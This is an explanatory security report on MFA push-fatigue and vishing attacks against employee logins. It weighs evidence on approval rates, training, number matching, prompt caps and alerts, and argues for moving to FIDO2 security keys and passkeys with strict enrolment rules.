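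Cisco's 5% could be consistent with Microsoft's 1%, because Cisco appears to count a series of prompts to one user as a single attack. If a typical attack had five prompts, a 1% chance of approval at each would give a success rate of about 5%. If it had only one, the chance per prompt would be 5%. Cisco describes the number of prompts only for users who accepted, so the rate per prompt is uncertain, but a fair guess is between 1% and 5%.

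The 5% also depends on which attacks Cisco found. According to Duo Labs' *Proactive threat hunting in Duo data*, analysts learn of some attacks from customers who suspect a compromise, and find others by searching for suspicious patterns, such as one network address with a high failure rate at many customers. The customer reports probably overrepresent successful attacks, while the searches probably overrepresent failed ones. Both methods might miss an attacker who sent one prompt from an unremarkable address and got immediate approval.

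Some of Cisco's other figures are larger but don't measure how often people approve false requests. Users who accepted fraudulent prompts were the underlying cause of 25% of the incidents that its response team handled in the first quarter of 2024. Successful push fatigue made up 16% of the MFA weaknesses the team observed over that whole year, according to Cisco Talos' *Identity-based threats* (2025). The team responds after something has gone wrong, so neither percentage accounts for how many people refused.

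Cisco Talos' *Phishing and MFA exploitation*, which covers attacks in 2025, reports that compromises involving malicious devices rose by 178%, largely because callers tricked administrators into registering the devices. It gives no new acceptance rate.

### What repetition adds

Let *p* be the chance that a user approves one false prompt. The chance that the user does not approve it is then 1 − *p*. If each response is independent, meaning that earlier prompts don't affect it, the chance of getting through *n* prompts without approving any is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, or (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one approval is the remainder:

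1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Chance of approval per prompt | After 5 prompts | After 20 prompts | After 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |

If a user approves 1% of false prompts, an attacker has a 50% chance of getting at least one approval after 69 prompts. CISA describes attackers sending hundreds, so even a user this accurate would probably approve one.

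Real people probably don't behave so regularly, and the formula can overstate or understate the risk. It overstates the risk when people differ from one another. Suppose one employee in ten approves 10% of the false prompts they receive and the other nine never approve any. The average approval rate for a first prompt is 1%, as before. But after 100 prompts to one randomly chosen employee, the chance of at least one approval is only about 10% instead of 63%, because nine in ten employees will refuse every prompt.

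Jubur and colleagues calculated that their attack's 68% success rate would rise to about 90% after two attempts and 97% after three, assuming that every attempt was equally likely to succeed. Yet over eight sessions each, four of their 20 participants never approved an attacker's prompt with mismatched details, while nine always did. If those four kept refusing, the success rate in this group could not exceed 80%. If the other seven were all equally likely to approve each prompt, two attempts would fool about 76% of the group and three about 79%.

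Email tests also show lasting differences between people. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 simulated phishing campaigns among 19,341 university employees. Those who had clicked on one test email clicked on the next 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for those who had not. The paper attributes most repeat clicking to stable differences between employees. But it estimates that the earlier click itself added between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points, and the upper end would account for most of the 10.7-point gap.

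*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, describes a trial at UC San Diego Health that tests how far such differences throw off the formula. Employees received an average of about seven and a half test emails each and clicked on 12.7% of them. If the chances of clicking had been independent, about 64% of employees would have clicked at least once. In fact 56% did, so the formula's estimate was somewhat too high. The error could be much larger for push fatigue, where prompts come a minute apart rather than a month apart like the test emails.

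The risk also falls if the user grows suspicious as the prompts continue.

Other effects raise the risk with each prompt. The user grows more annoyed, and a longer series is more likely to coincide with one of the user's own logins, when a false prompt is hardest to refuse. The attacker may also give a false explanation partway through, as the Uber attacker said he did, and the user could then be many times more likely to approve the next prompt than the first.

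The formula suits an attacker who sends one prompt to each of many employees better than one who sends many prompts to a single person, because different employees' answers are mostly independent, although colleagues may warn each other. If employees approve an average of 1% of false prompts, an attacker who prompts 100 randomly chosen employees has a 63% chance of at least one approval, even if some employees are far more careless than others. For repeated prompts to one person, a security team could reasonably assume a 1% to 5% chance of approval for each of the first few, but should treat any figure for the hundredth as a guess.

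### Whether training lowers the odds

The strongest evidence on training concerns email, and the trial at UC San Diego Health is among the best available because it had a proper control group. The trial ran from January to October 2023, and its results were published in 2025. It randomly assigned 19,789 employees to five groups of nearly 4,000. In each of eight months, the organisation sent every employee one simulated phishing email from a set of ten. Employees in the control group who clicked the link saw an ordinary error page. Those in the other four groups saw a training page, which was either interactive or static and gave either general advice or advice about that email.

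The trained groups' failure rate was on average 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. Ho and colleagues estimated a 9.5% relative reduction after adjusting for the choice of email and other factors. The wording of the email had a much larger effect. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while almost 31% clicked on one about vacation policy. Employees who had recently taken the organisation's mandatory annual security course did no better than those who had taken it long before.

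Part of the reason may be that people spent little time on the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Employees who finished an interactive session were about 19% less likely to fail later tests than those who did not. Those who chose to finish may have been more careful to begin with, but Ho and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, since employees who finished a static page showed no such improvement.

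Nobody knows whether training has the same effect on push prompts, but an effect of that size would make little difference. As a rough calculation, if training cut the chance of approving each prompt from 1% to 0.9%, the chance of approving at least one of 100 prompts would fall from 63% to about 60%.

Other email studies are not much more encouraging. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), an earlier company trial, showed a voluntary training page to half of its participants after they clicked. The page did not help. In that half, 801 people clicked on two or more emails, compared with 647 in the other half. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) followed a continuous training programme through 2024 and used a round of emails sent in January, before any training, as its baseline. Comparisons over time are hard to interpret because one email can attract more than 15 times as many clicks as another.

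The content of the training page may make some difference. Hydari and colleagues found that clicking on one test email barely predicted clicking on the next when the page urged people to report suspicious messages or explained how they exploit emotions and mental shortcuts. Pages that marked up the warning signs in the email did slightly worse than others. These results come from comparing campaigns without random assignment, so they are better treated as ideas to test in a trial than as proof.

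The evidence on phone calls is thinner still. Verizon (2026) found that the median click rate was 40% higher for simulated attacks by routes such as voice and text message than for simulated emails. The medians were 2% and 1.4%, according to Help Net Security's *Keepnet contributes voice and SMS phishing data to the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026), an announcement from Keepnet, which sells such simulations. Keepnet acknowledges that the voice and text sample is small.

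A click rate is also a poor guide to what happens on a live helpdesk call. No controlled trial of training against such calls seems to have been published in 2025 or 2026, so a firm that trains agents like Owen has no measured effect to rely on.

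## Strengthening the login prompt with number matching and limits

Training seems to make only a small difference to how often people approve false requests, so an organisation that keeps push prompts has to change the prompts or the rules for sending them. The main option is number matching, but prompts that display a number differ in important ways.

### Four prompt designs

Suppose again that an attacker with Nadia's password starts a login just as she logs in at her desk, and two prompts reach her phone.

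With tap to approve, the identity platform checks only that the approval came from the user's registered phone, then opens whichever session the prompt belongs to.

With compare and confirm, the platform creates a random code for each login and displays it on both the login screen and the prompt. Nadia should approve only if the codes match. This gives her a way to tell the prompts apart, but the platform cannot check whether she compared the codes. If she taps "approve" without looking, the login goes ahead, however long the code is.

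In the third design, the phone shows a short list of numbers and Nadia picks the one on her login screen. The right answer to the attacker's prompt is the number on the attacker's screen, which she can't see. But someone who just wants the prompt to go away might pick a number anyway, and with a list of three, they would be right a third of the time. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) reject lists for this reason.

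In the fourth design, the phone shows an empty box, and Nadia types in the number from her login screen. Microsoft's Authenticator app uses two digits. Duo lets the organisation choose between three and six, according to Boston University's *Verified Duo Push*.

The last column of the table gives the chance that a user lets the attacker in when responding to the attacker's prompt without any information.

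| Design | What the user does | What the platform checks | Chance that a blind response succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tap to approve | Taps a button | That the answer came from the registered phone | 100% |
| Compare and confirm | Compares two codes, then taps a button | The same | 100% |
| Choose from a list | Picks the number on the login screen | That the choice matches that login | 33% with three numbers |
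| Type the number | Copies the number from the login screen | That the entry matches that login | 1% with two digits, 0.1% with three, 0.0001% with six |

Typing the number binds Nadia's approval to a specific login because the platform compares the numbers for her. If she opens the attacker's prompt by mistake and types the number from her own screen, the platform rejects it because it doesn't match the attacker's number, even if she notices nothing wrong.

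In *Countering Concurrent Login Attacks in “Just Tap” Push-based Authentication*, Prakash, Chua and colleagues proposed a set of designs based on the same principle. In one, the user drags a key in whichever of eight directions the login screen indicates. Another uses a two-digit number and a scrambled keypad. They had first simulated simultaneous logins using plain prompts, with 75 pairs of users and attackers. Only 5% of people raised doubts, and most approved both requests. In a separate usability study with 40 participants, several of the new designs rated about as well as the plain tap.

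A short number is less of a weakness here than in a password. The attacker can see the number but needs Nadia to enter it on her phone. She would have to guess it, and she has little reason to try. Even if the 1% of users who accept a first plain prompt all typed two random digits instead, only about one user in 10,000 would let the attacker in.

The length of the number matters more when Nadia and an attacker log in at the same time. Their numbers will match about once in a hundred times with two digits, and once in a million with six. If they match, Nadia's entry could approve either login.

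### The evidence for number matching

Weinert wrote in 2022 that number matching and added context (location and application details) had "eliminated" fatigue attacks in Microsoft's studies of live customer environments. Weinert didn't say how many customers took part, how long the studies lasted, or how many attacks there were before and after. "Eliminated" could mean that attackers stopped sending repeated prompts, or that they kept sending them and nobody approved one. The claim also covers both features together, so readers can't tell how much each contributed.

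The claim is still plausible for simple push fatigue, because an annoyed user can't stop the prompts by tapping a button to approve one. CISA argues that this also discourages attackers from sending many prompts. But a study that counted only fatigue attacks would miss an attacker who switched to another method.

The best published experiment, reported in *Usability and Security Analysis of the Compare-and-Confirm Method* (Jubur, Saxena and Reegu, 2025), tested a weaker design. In it, 65 people each logged in to a test account 24 times, with half of the logins on a computer with a separate phone and half on the phone alone. In half of the sessions, the code in the prompt differed from the one on the login screen, as it would if the prompt belonged to an attacker's login. Participants knew they could deny anything suspicious.

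Participants approved 97.1% of the genuine prompts and 49.6% of the false ones. Six-character codes worked no better than four-character ones. Participants took an average of 8.08 seconds to respond whether or not the codes matched, so a mismatch didn't seem to make them stop and think. Yet 72% said afterwards that they had always or often checked the code.

The codes clearly helped some participants. Jubur and colleagues call the detection rate close to chance, but people tapping at random would have approved genuine and false prompts equally often, and the participants did not. It is less certain that they did better than with plain prompts. The 2025 paper compares its detection rate of about 50% with 31% in the 2021 experiment on plain prompts, but the earlier experiment sent two false prompts in each attack and counted a failure if the participant approved either, which gave people more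 chances to make a mistake.

The 49.6% measures how often people fail to compare the codes, so it doesn't apply to the typed version, which doesn't rely on that comparison. In the paper's example, the login screen shows L1BO and the phone shows JX0E. A participant who ignores the difference and taps "approve" lets the attacker in. If the phone showed an empty box instead, the same participant would copy L1BO from the screen, and the server would refuse the login because the correct code is JX0E. Jubur and colleagues themselves suggest that designers make users enter or select the code.

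Their participants were mostly young and comfortable with technology, and they had nothing of their own to lose, so the rate might differ in an ordinary workplace. It is still high enough to rule out compare and confirm as a serious defence against well-timed prompts. The case for typing the number relies on how the method works and on Microsoft's unpublished data, since neither source gives an acceptance rate for typed prompts under attack.

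### When a caller supplies the number

Number matching relies on users getting the number from their own login screen. Okta's *Phishing kits adapt to the script of callers* (2026) describes how attackers get around this by asking the victim over the phone to choose or enter a particular number. The attacker, who started the login, can see this number. The victim enters it, believing that the caller works in IT. The platform then receives the right number from the right phone and cannot detect that the attacker supplied it.

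The approval still applies only to the login that produced the number, but the victim is wrong about who is logging in. Weinert recognised in 2022 that an attacker could pass the number to a user through another channel, and wrote that users shouldn't accept a number sent that way.

Okta sells a phishing-resistant alternative and doesn't report how often these calls succeed, but the weakness is in the design. NIST doesn't count any method that relies on manual entry as phishing-resistant, because an impostor can relay whatever the user enters.

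Number matching would therefore have made little difference at Twitter, where the hackers were already talking to employees while logging in as them. At Uber, it would probably have stopped an attacker who relied on repeated prompts alone. If the attacker also messaged the contractor on WhatsApp, as he claimed, he could have sent the number, but the contractor would have had to respond before that login expired. Number matching would not have helped in the attacks that Okta described in 2023, because the helpdesk removed the second factor.

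Forcing attackers to talk to their victims is still worthwhile, because an attacker can send plain prompts to hundreds of employees but can hold only one conversation at a time. Okta reports that skilled callers now sell their services to other criminals, so this advantage may be shrinking.

A simple staff rule can help. The University of South Dakota's *Duo Verified Push & Risk Based Authentication* tells users that the IT department will never call or message them to ask them to enter a code in the Duo app. Anyone who gets such a request should assume that their password is compromised and change it. Nadia can follow this rule without judging whether a caller sounds genuine, as long as her IT department never breaks it. According to Okta, some banks and cryptocurrency exchanges are also trying out live checks, in which a customer opens the company's app to see whether they are talking to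 one of its staff.

### Location and application details

A prompt can also show which application the login is for and roughly where it comes from, which tells the approver a little about what is being requested and by whom. If Nadia is in Leeds and the prompt shows Lisbon, she has a reason to refuse even if it arrives just as she is logging in.

Participants in the 2021 experiment were less likely to approve a false prompt when these details differed from their own, but they still approved it in most sessions. The details help least against a careful attacker. Prakash and colleagues note that attackers can fake a location, and that the place names and coordinates in prompts are too imprecise to identify a login. A company VPN can also make genuine logins appear to come from another city, so staff learn to ignore the location.

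The application name may be more useful. Someone who is opening their email has good reason to question a prompt for an administrator's console. But the name doesn't help if the attacker is logging in to the same application, or if a caller has already explained why the prompt will look odd.

### Caps and lockouts

A cap on prompts prevents long barrages without depending on the user's judgement. If a user had a 1% chance of approving each plain prompt, a cap of five would limit the total risk to about 5%. The benefit is smaller against the attacks that Cisco Talos observed, because most of the users who accepted had received no more than five requests.

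NIST recommends a reasonable limit on the rate or total number of push notifications since the last successful login, but doesn't require one. For short codes, it requires the platform to disable the phone or other device as a way of logging in after at most 100 consecutive failed attempts. NIST chose 100 with six-digit codes in mind, where that many guesses would succeed only about once in 10,000 cases. A limit of 100 would be far too high for plain prompts.

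With a stricter lockout, anyone with Nadia's password could deliberately lock her out and stop her from working. She would then have to register her phone again. If that meant ringing Owen, she would be going through account recovery, the process that the most damaging callers exploit. NIST's limit reflects this trade-off between guesses and recoveries. Pausing prompts temporarily, with another secure way to log in, would avoid many of these recovery calls.

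If the count resets whenever Nadia logs in successfully, a few false prompts a day may never reach the cap. A security team could catch these prompts by keeping a second count over several weeks.

### Forced password changes

A cap on login prompts stops them only temporarily, because the attacker can trigger more until the user changes the password. NIST requires a password change when there is evidence of compromise, although it bars routine periodic changes.

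Weinert describes how Microsoft's platform can automate this. If a login looks risky, for example because it comes from an unfamiliar place, and nobody approves the prompt, the platform raises the user's risk level to match. An organisation with the right licence can then require users at that level to change their password at their next login. Users don't have to report the prompt, which is useful because many people let unwanted prompts expire.

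The platform should stop sending prompts while a user is changing their password. *Broken Access* (Akanda, Mahdad and Saxena, 2025) found that Google sent users to a password-change page after they denied a prompt. An attacker could then trigger another prompt during the change, and the user might approve it, thinking it was part of the process.

### Alerts, and the yes after several refusals

Duo checks its login records for patterns of failed prompts, treating a pattern aimed at one user as possible "push harassment" and a similar one across many users as a possible "push spray". It also checks whether a user has marked a login as fraudulent and whether someone appears to have travelled impossibly fast between logins. When activity looks unusual, Duo can require a stronger method than a plain tap, such as a typed code. This saves most users from typing, but an attacker whose first login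 looks ordinary will still trigger a plain prompt.

The contractor at Uber refused several requests and then accepted one. An alert for that sequence would have gone off only as the attacker got in, when the session was already open. For the alert to be useful, the platform would also have had to hold the new session until the security team reached the contractor on a number already on record.

Such an alert has to ignore many harmless failures. *DuoLungo* found 1,624 timed-out prompts and only 42 denials among about 44,000 logins with a correct password to a university computer system. That is about one timeout per 27 logins, and many of those users presumably tried again and succeeded. An alert for every timeout followed by an approval would mostly flag users who had missed the first prompt because they were away from their phone.

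A denial is a much stronger signal, and denials occur about once in a thousand logins, so a security team could investigate every one. But an alert based only on denials would miss most attacks, since most of the failed attacks in Cisco Talos's data ended in no response. A sensible compromise would be to alert on any denial followed by an approval, and on a series of timeouts followed by an approval from an unfamiliar device or place.

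### Where the plain button survives

Microsoft turned on number matching for all users of its Authenticator app by 8 June 2023, according to a company notice reproduced by Petri, an IT news site. It had planned to do so in February but delayed the change after hearing from customers. Users cannot opt out.

Some connections still use "approve" and "deny" buttons, however. Microsoft lists unpatched versions of Windows Server and some connections through its Network Policy Server, which many companies use for VPN logins. On those Network Policy Server connections, users who haven't registered a method that generates codes still see the old buttons. Twitter's hackers came in through a VPN, so an administrator should test the VPN login before assuming that number matching protects the whole company.

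Microsoft also allows a yes-or-no prompt when someone logs in to one of its mobile apps on the phone that runs Authenticator. Microsoft says this adds no risk because the prompt appears only on the device that started the login. A remote attacker would start the login on a different device, so the yes-or-no prompt would not appear.

Akanda and colleagues found a more worrying exception in a Microsoft login that asked users to pick a number from a list. After the user refused a request, later requests had only "approve" and "deny" buttons, so the protection disappeared once an attack was under way. Microsoft's current documentation describes typed numbers, so this may no longer happen, but it is a good reason to test what users see after denying a request.

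### What stronger prompts cost users

The 2,559 people in *DuoLungo*, most of them students, took an average of 7.82 seconds to approve a plain login prompt, or 9.29 seconds if the slowest 5% are included. The time is counted from when the correct password is entered, so it includes finding the phone. Someone who answers two prompts a day, 225 working days a year, would spend about an hour a year on them. Each extra second per prompt spent typing a number would add seven and a half minutes a year.

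Failed logins are probably more annoying. In the same study, 4.35% of logins with a correct password failed at the Duo step. Of the 57 people who answered a survey, 25 had at some point been unable to log in because of Duo. Number matching doesn't help someone whose phone is out of reach, and Microsoft doesn't support it on smartwatches, so users can't approve these logins from a watch.

People also seem to like typing a little less than tapping. In the *DuoLungo* survey, 74% were fine with plain prompts or could tolerate them, compared with 64% for codes. This is only a rough guide to number matching, because only 25 people answered the question about codes, and their codes went from the phone to the computer rather than from the computer to the phone.

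The difficulties can be worse for blind people and others who use screen readers, which read the contents of a screen aloud. Akanda and colleagues tested 12 login methods with six screen readers, turning the speech back into text and scoring its similarity to the original. News articles scored between 75% and 90%. Duo's plain prompt scored 45% on an iPhone and 31% on an Android phone, while Microsoft's list of numbers scored 68% and 41%. The measure counts unimportant text as well as instructions, and no blind users took part, so the scores indicate where problems are likely but not how many people would fail.

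Some of these problems could help an attacker. With Google and Duo, an attacker's newer prompt could replace the genuine one, so the user might hear only the attacker's. Some screen readers also read a login code as a single number, such as "one thousand two hundred thirty-four", which is harder to copy than separate digits. Longer codes would make this worse. An organisation should test the typed prompt with the screen readers its staff use, and offer another secure method to anyone who finds it unworkable.

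### Current US guidance

In 2022, CISA described number matching as an interim measure for organisations that could not yet adopt phishing-resistant authentication. It was still directing state and local governments to that advice in 2025.

In July 2025, NIST stopped accepting "compare and confirm" in its guidelines, citing fatigue attacks and the risk that users approve without comparing. The 49.6% approval rate supports that decision.

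Users must instead transfer a secret of at least six digits or the equivalent, by typing it or scanning a barcode. On a plain reading, Microsoft's two-digit number is too short, and Duo's typed code is long enough only if the organisation sets it to six digits. The guidelines are voluntary for private companies outside federal work, and for them a two-digit number is still a large improvement on an approve button alone.

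Even a six-digit number is not enough for federal agencies, which NIST says must require phishing-resistant authentication for staff, contractors and partners who use federal information systems. Other services that follow the guidelines at the middle of NIST's three assurance levels must offer it as an option.

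## Replacing the prompt with security keys and passkeys

Number matching fails when a caller supplies the number, because the user still has to copy the number from one screen to another. Logging in with a cryptographic key removes that step. The usual method is FIDO2, a set of open standards that current browsers, phones and computers support. An employee can store the key on a security key, a small device that plugs into a computer or taps against a phone, or as a passkey on an ordinary phone or laptop. In a July announcement, Microsoft (2026) distinguished synced passkeys, which a service such as Apple's iCloud Keychain copies to a person's other devices, from device-bound passkeys, which stay on a single phone, computer or security key.

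### How a key logs someone in

Suppose Nadia's firm gives her a security key. She registers it once, on the firm's genuine login page, and the device creates a pair of linked keys for that site alone. The private key never leaves the device, while the identity platform stores the public key with her account. The platform uses the public key to check signatures made by the private key. The public key can't be used to produce signatures, so a thief who copies the platform's records still can't log in as Nadia.

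A login then works as follows:

1. The platform sends Nadia's browser a challenge, which is a long random number that it will accept only once.
2. The browser passes the challenge to the security key, along with the address of the page she is on.
3. The security key looks for a private key that it created for that site. If it finds one, Nadia touches the device, and enters a PIN or gives a fingerprint if the firm requires it.
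4. The device signs the challenge and the address together, and the browser sends the signature to the platform.
5. The platform checks that the signature matches Nadia's public key, that the challenge is the one it just sent, and that the address is its own. If all three are right, it opens a session.

Now suppose Nadia is on a copy of the login page at a similar address, like the one the Twitter hackers used. The person running the copy can fetch a challenge from the real site and pass it on, but Nadia's browser still gives the security key the copy's address. The security key has no private key for that address, so it signs nothing. Even if it did sign, the signature would cover the wrong address and the real site would reject it. Nadia doesn't have to notice that the page is a copy. Twitter described this to its users as moving the burden of protecting against phishing from a person to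 a device.

Push fatigue stops working because when an attacker enters Nadia's password on another computer, the request for a key appears on that computer and her phone gets no notification. If she uses a passkey on her phone to log in to a computer, the computer displays a QR code for the phone to scan, and the two must be within Bluetooth range of each other. There is no numeric code for a caller to ask for, and Nadia's PIN would be no use to them because it only unlocks the device in her hand.

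The protection covers only the login. Someone who controls Nadia's computer remotely can use any session she opens on it. Attackers can also get around the protection with a device code login, which exists for equipment without a proper keyboard, such as a meeting-room screen. The equipment displays a short code, and the user enters it on the genuine login page from another computer. An attacker can start such a login and talk Nadia into entering the code. She is on the right site, so her key works normally, but the attacker's device gets the access. In a September report on a series of intrusions, Microsoft (2026) described attackers doing this and recommended blocking device code logins except where a business really needs them.

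### Cloudflare and Twilio

In July 2022 attackers texted employees of the internet infrastructure firm Cloudflare and the communications firm Twilio links to copies of their company's login page. Both companies published accounts in August, and Cloudflare suspected, based on evidence from the attackers' server, that the same people were behind both attacks.

At least 76 Cloudflare employees received phishing messages linking to a fake login page in less than a minute, according to Cloudflare (2022). The page relayed passwords to the attacker immediately and was built to ask for a one-time code next. Three employees entered their passwords. The attacker tried to log in but could not get past the security key that every Cloudflare application required, and the company found no sign that any system had been compromised.

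Twilio fared worse. According to its *Incident Report* (2022), the attackers sent hundreds of messages to current and former staff, and some employees entered their credentials, which the attackers used to open internal administrative tools. The breach affected 209 of Twilio's more than 270,000 customers. The attackers also added devices to the accounts of 93 users of Authy, Twilio's app for login codes. Twilio thinks the same people had also got in briefly in June by phoning an employee.

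The companies differed in more than the keys. Twilio's staff seem to have received more messages. Cloudflare's employees began reporting theirs about a minute after the first went out, and within three minutes the security team had blocked the fake site on company devices. The site was offline after 37 minutes. Twilio learned of the intrusion on 4 August, some weeks after the messages, and last saw unauthorised activity on 9 August. Twilio doesn't say which second factor its employees were using, although it says the wider campaign collected one-time codes.

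The best evidence is therefore in Cloudflare's logs, which record login attempts that had the correct password but failed at the security key step. Quick reporting can't explain those failures. The three employees made the same mistake as employees at Twilio, and they would probably have typed in codes too if Cloudflare had relied on them.

Three people is a tiny sample, and Cloudflare sells the products it used to enforce the keys. The company also reported no successful phishing attack since it introduced them. A later post by Cloudflare (2022) says it had used only phishing-resistant second factors since February 2021, so that record covered about a year and a half. Twilio gave FIDO2 keys to all its employees after the breach.

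### Google's count of stopped attacks

The best-known figures on security keys come from Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover*. They studied the extra checks Google makes when a login or account recovery looks suspicious. Using records from February to May 2018, they identified 300,000 checks given to automated bots, 50,867 to people using phished passwords, and 453 to attackers targeting particular victims, and counted how often the attackers passed.

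The table gives the share of checks that the attacker did not pass, with the margin of error in percentage points.

| Check | Bots | Phishing | Targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security key | 100% (±25) | 100% (±28) | Stopped both of two attacks |
| Prompt on a phone | 100% (±1) | 99% (±1) | 90% (±9) |
| Code from an app | 100% (±3) | 94% (±7) | No figure |
| Code by text message | 100% (±1) | 96% (±1) | 76% (±6) |
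| Code sent to a backup email address | 100% (±1) | 92% (±3) | No figure |
| Naming the backup email address | 73% (±2) | 68% (±1) | 79% (±26) |
| Naming the phone number on the account | 100% (±16) | 26% (±1) | 50% (±20) |
| Naming the last login location | 100% (±28) | 10% (±2) | No figure |

People often quote the 100% block rate for security keys without its margin of error. The margins are wide enough to imply only about 15 bot attempts and 12 phishing attempts against accounts with keys. A method that let through one attack in five would still have roughly a 7% chance of stopping 12 in a row. The study is consistent with keys being perfect, but its samples are too small to show that keys beat the 99% for phone prompts.

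The 99% figure probably also overstates how well prompts work, because the study counts a check as successful if the attacker gave up or switched to a different one. Phishers skipped 45% of the prompts in this way, so many of those prompts may never have faced a serious attempt. Against targeted attackers, who were more patient, prompts let through one attempt in ten and text messages about one in four. The attacks date from 2018, before the calling campaigns described here, so both figures could be worse now.

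The bottom rows matter for helpdesks because they show that phishers could supply the phone number on the account in about three-quarters of cases. The phishers had probably asked the victim for it on the same fake page as the password.

Meyer and colleagues give no failure rate for keys in their later study of business accounts. The case for keys rests mainly on how they work, and the counts so far don't contradict it.

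### Twitter's switch

After the 2020 breach, Twitter promised to speed up its move to security keys, and it finished in 2021. TechTarget's *Twitter details internal Yubico security key rollout* describes the rollout to 5,500 employee accounts. Twitter first made keys optional at login so that people could register them as they arrived by post. It gave a month's notice of the date when it would require keys and turn off its older second factors. About 90% of accounts had a key by that date, and the rest followed within another month as people came back from holiday or leave. The migration took less than three months, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

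Security keys would probably have kept out the hackers who made the July 2020 calls. The fake VPN page would still have collected passwords, but the hackers could not have obtained a signature for the real page. However, the published accounts of the rollout give no figures on later attacks, so they are better evidence that a large company can switch to keys quickly than of how much safer the switch made it.

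### Callers who offer to set up a passkey

Attackers have since used the move to passkeys as a pretext. *Welcome to BlackFile* (Larsen, McLellan and colleagues, 2026) describes an extortion group that Google tracks as UNC6671. Since early 2026 the group has targeted dozens of organisations in North America, Australia and Britain. Its hired callers pose as IT staff and tell employees that they must move to a passkey or update their MFA. They often ring employees on their personal phones, which keeps the conversation away from the company's security tools and normal support channels.

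The rest of the attack works much as it did at Twitter in 2020. The employee enters their password on a fake login page, and the attacker immediately enters it on the real site. This triggers an MFA request, which the employee completes, thinking it is part of the setup. The attacker then registers their own device on the account. In one case, the group went on to download more than a million files.

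The calls work without breaking the passkey because the employee still has an older sign-in method that a caller can exploit. Microsoft found the same in the intrusions it investigated, where attackers often used the passkey only as a pretext for an ordinary fake login page or a device code.

The story is hard to doubt because it is nearly true. According to Microsoft's *MC1426371* (2026), a notice to administrators, passkeys became the default in Entra, Microsoft's business login service, on 1 September 2026. Entra now prompts users to register a passkey if they verify their logins by text message or voice call, and from February 2027 they will have to register one before they can log in. An employee told that passkeys are becoming compulsory may well have read the same thing in a genuine email from IT.

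*Vishing actors target Entra passkey enrollment*, an Okta report (Bordjiba, 2026), describes a second group, which Okta tracks as O-UNC-066 and does not link to UNC6671. The group's fake pages walk the employee through an imitation of passkey registration that registers nothing. Meanwhile, the attacker probably adds their own passkey to the real account. Bordjiba inferred this from the code behind the pages and had not directly observed a compromised Microsoft account.

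If the inference is right, the call undermines a useful safeguard, the email Microsoft sends users whenever their account gains a passkey. That email would normally alarm Nadia, but after this call she would take it as confirmation that the setup had worked. The firm's security team should also get the notice, because it hasn't heard the caller's story.

Okta describes a group, active since at least June 2026, that looks for companies whose staff can reset their own passwords online. A caller from the group starts a reset and persuades the employee to approve it. The caller uses the company's real site rather than a fake page, so checking the web address would not help the employee.

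These groups may continue under new names. UNC6671's BlackFile site closed in May with a message that it was shutting down "under this name", and by September Microsoft was tracking a splinter group that used a different name.

### Rules for adding and removing methods

An account is only as secure as the weakest way to log in to it or add a new login method. If Nadia has a passkey but can also log in with a text message, an attacker will choose the text message. A firm gets the full benefit of keys only when it turns off the alternatives, including those in the password reset process.

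The same reasoning applies to enrolment. Okta recommends that users prove their identity with a phishing-resistant method before they add or change any other. Under that rule, an attacker who has tricked Nadia out of a password and a code can't register a device, because that step requires a signature from a key she already has. Microsoft advises firms to require a fresh login for each change, accept changes only from company-managed devices or known locations, and block them when the login looks risky.

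A new employee has no existing key to approve the registration of their first one. Okta's strictest option is to hand out security keys that the company has already registered. A cheaper option is to allow weaker checks for the first few days, but only from a trusted network. Microsoft is dropping the requirement to set up text messages or another older method before registering a passkey. This leaves no weak method on the account, but a password alone can then be enough to register the first passkey. A firm that allows this should also restrict the device or network, or someone with a stolen password could register a passkey before the employee does.

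Firms also need to watch for new enrolments, because an attacker can register a device and leave it unused until later. In one of Microsoft's cases, the attacker seems to have registered an authenticator app days before the main intrusion, and later logins passed MFA without the employee's involvement. NIST requires platforms to record when someone adds a login method and recommends recording the network address or device involved (reproduced in Sakimura, 2025, *On NIST SP800-63-4 and the Binding Level of Assurance*).

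During a rollout, everybody is registering a passkey, so an alert for every new one would be useless. Two narrower alerts should work better. Larsen and colleagues suggest one for a new sign-in method that appears just after failed or abandoned MFA attempts. The other is for any new phone number or code-generating app. Attackers typically add these, according to Microsoft, while employees moving to passkeys have little reason to.

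Changing the password leaves the attacker's device enrolled on the account and may leave sessions open, so the security team must also remove the device and end every session. Okta's *Suspicious authenticator enrollment* explains how to automate both. Staff reports also matter because a call to a personal phone leaves no trace in company records. Microsoft found that an employee's memory of such a call was sometimes the only evidence of how an intrusion began. Cloudflare did not reprimand the three people who had entered their passwords, which makes the next person more likely to speak up.

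### A rollout order and its costs

A sensible order closes the enrolment gap before it gives callers a new story to tell.

1. Restrict who can add a login method, and from where. Tell staff that they will always start enrolment themselves, from a page on the company intranet, and that IT will never phone to begin it.
2. Give keys to administrators and to helpdesk agents like Owen, who can reset other people's accounts. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) also puts users with access to sensitive data in the first group.
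3. Let everyone else register while the old methods still work, as Twitter did.
4. Once a person has two working keys or passkeys on separate devices, remove their older methods and require one of the two for any further change. Okta suggests moving people into the stricter group one at a time, so the firm is not waiting for its slowest employee.
5. Announce a date on which the older methods end for everyone, and plan for the tenth or so who will miss it.

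The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind the standards, quotes a Cloudflare team member who called "selective enforcement", or requiring keys for some uses before others, one of the biggest reasons the company's project succeeded. This approach also shows which older applications can't accept keys. Cloudflare put its own access service in front of those applications, and other firms may have to buy a similar service or replace the software.

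Microsoft says that moving to passkeys carries no additional cost, which is fair for the licence but leaves out staff time and support. At an assumed £50 each, two security keys for every employee of a 300-person haulage firm would cost £30,000 before postage. Keeping the old methods will also cost money, because from February 2027 Microsoft's customers will have to pay a telecoms provider for any text messages and calls they still use.

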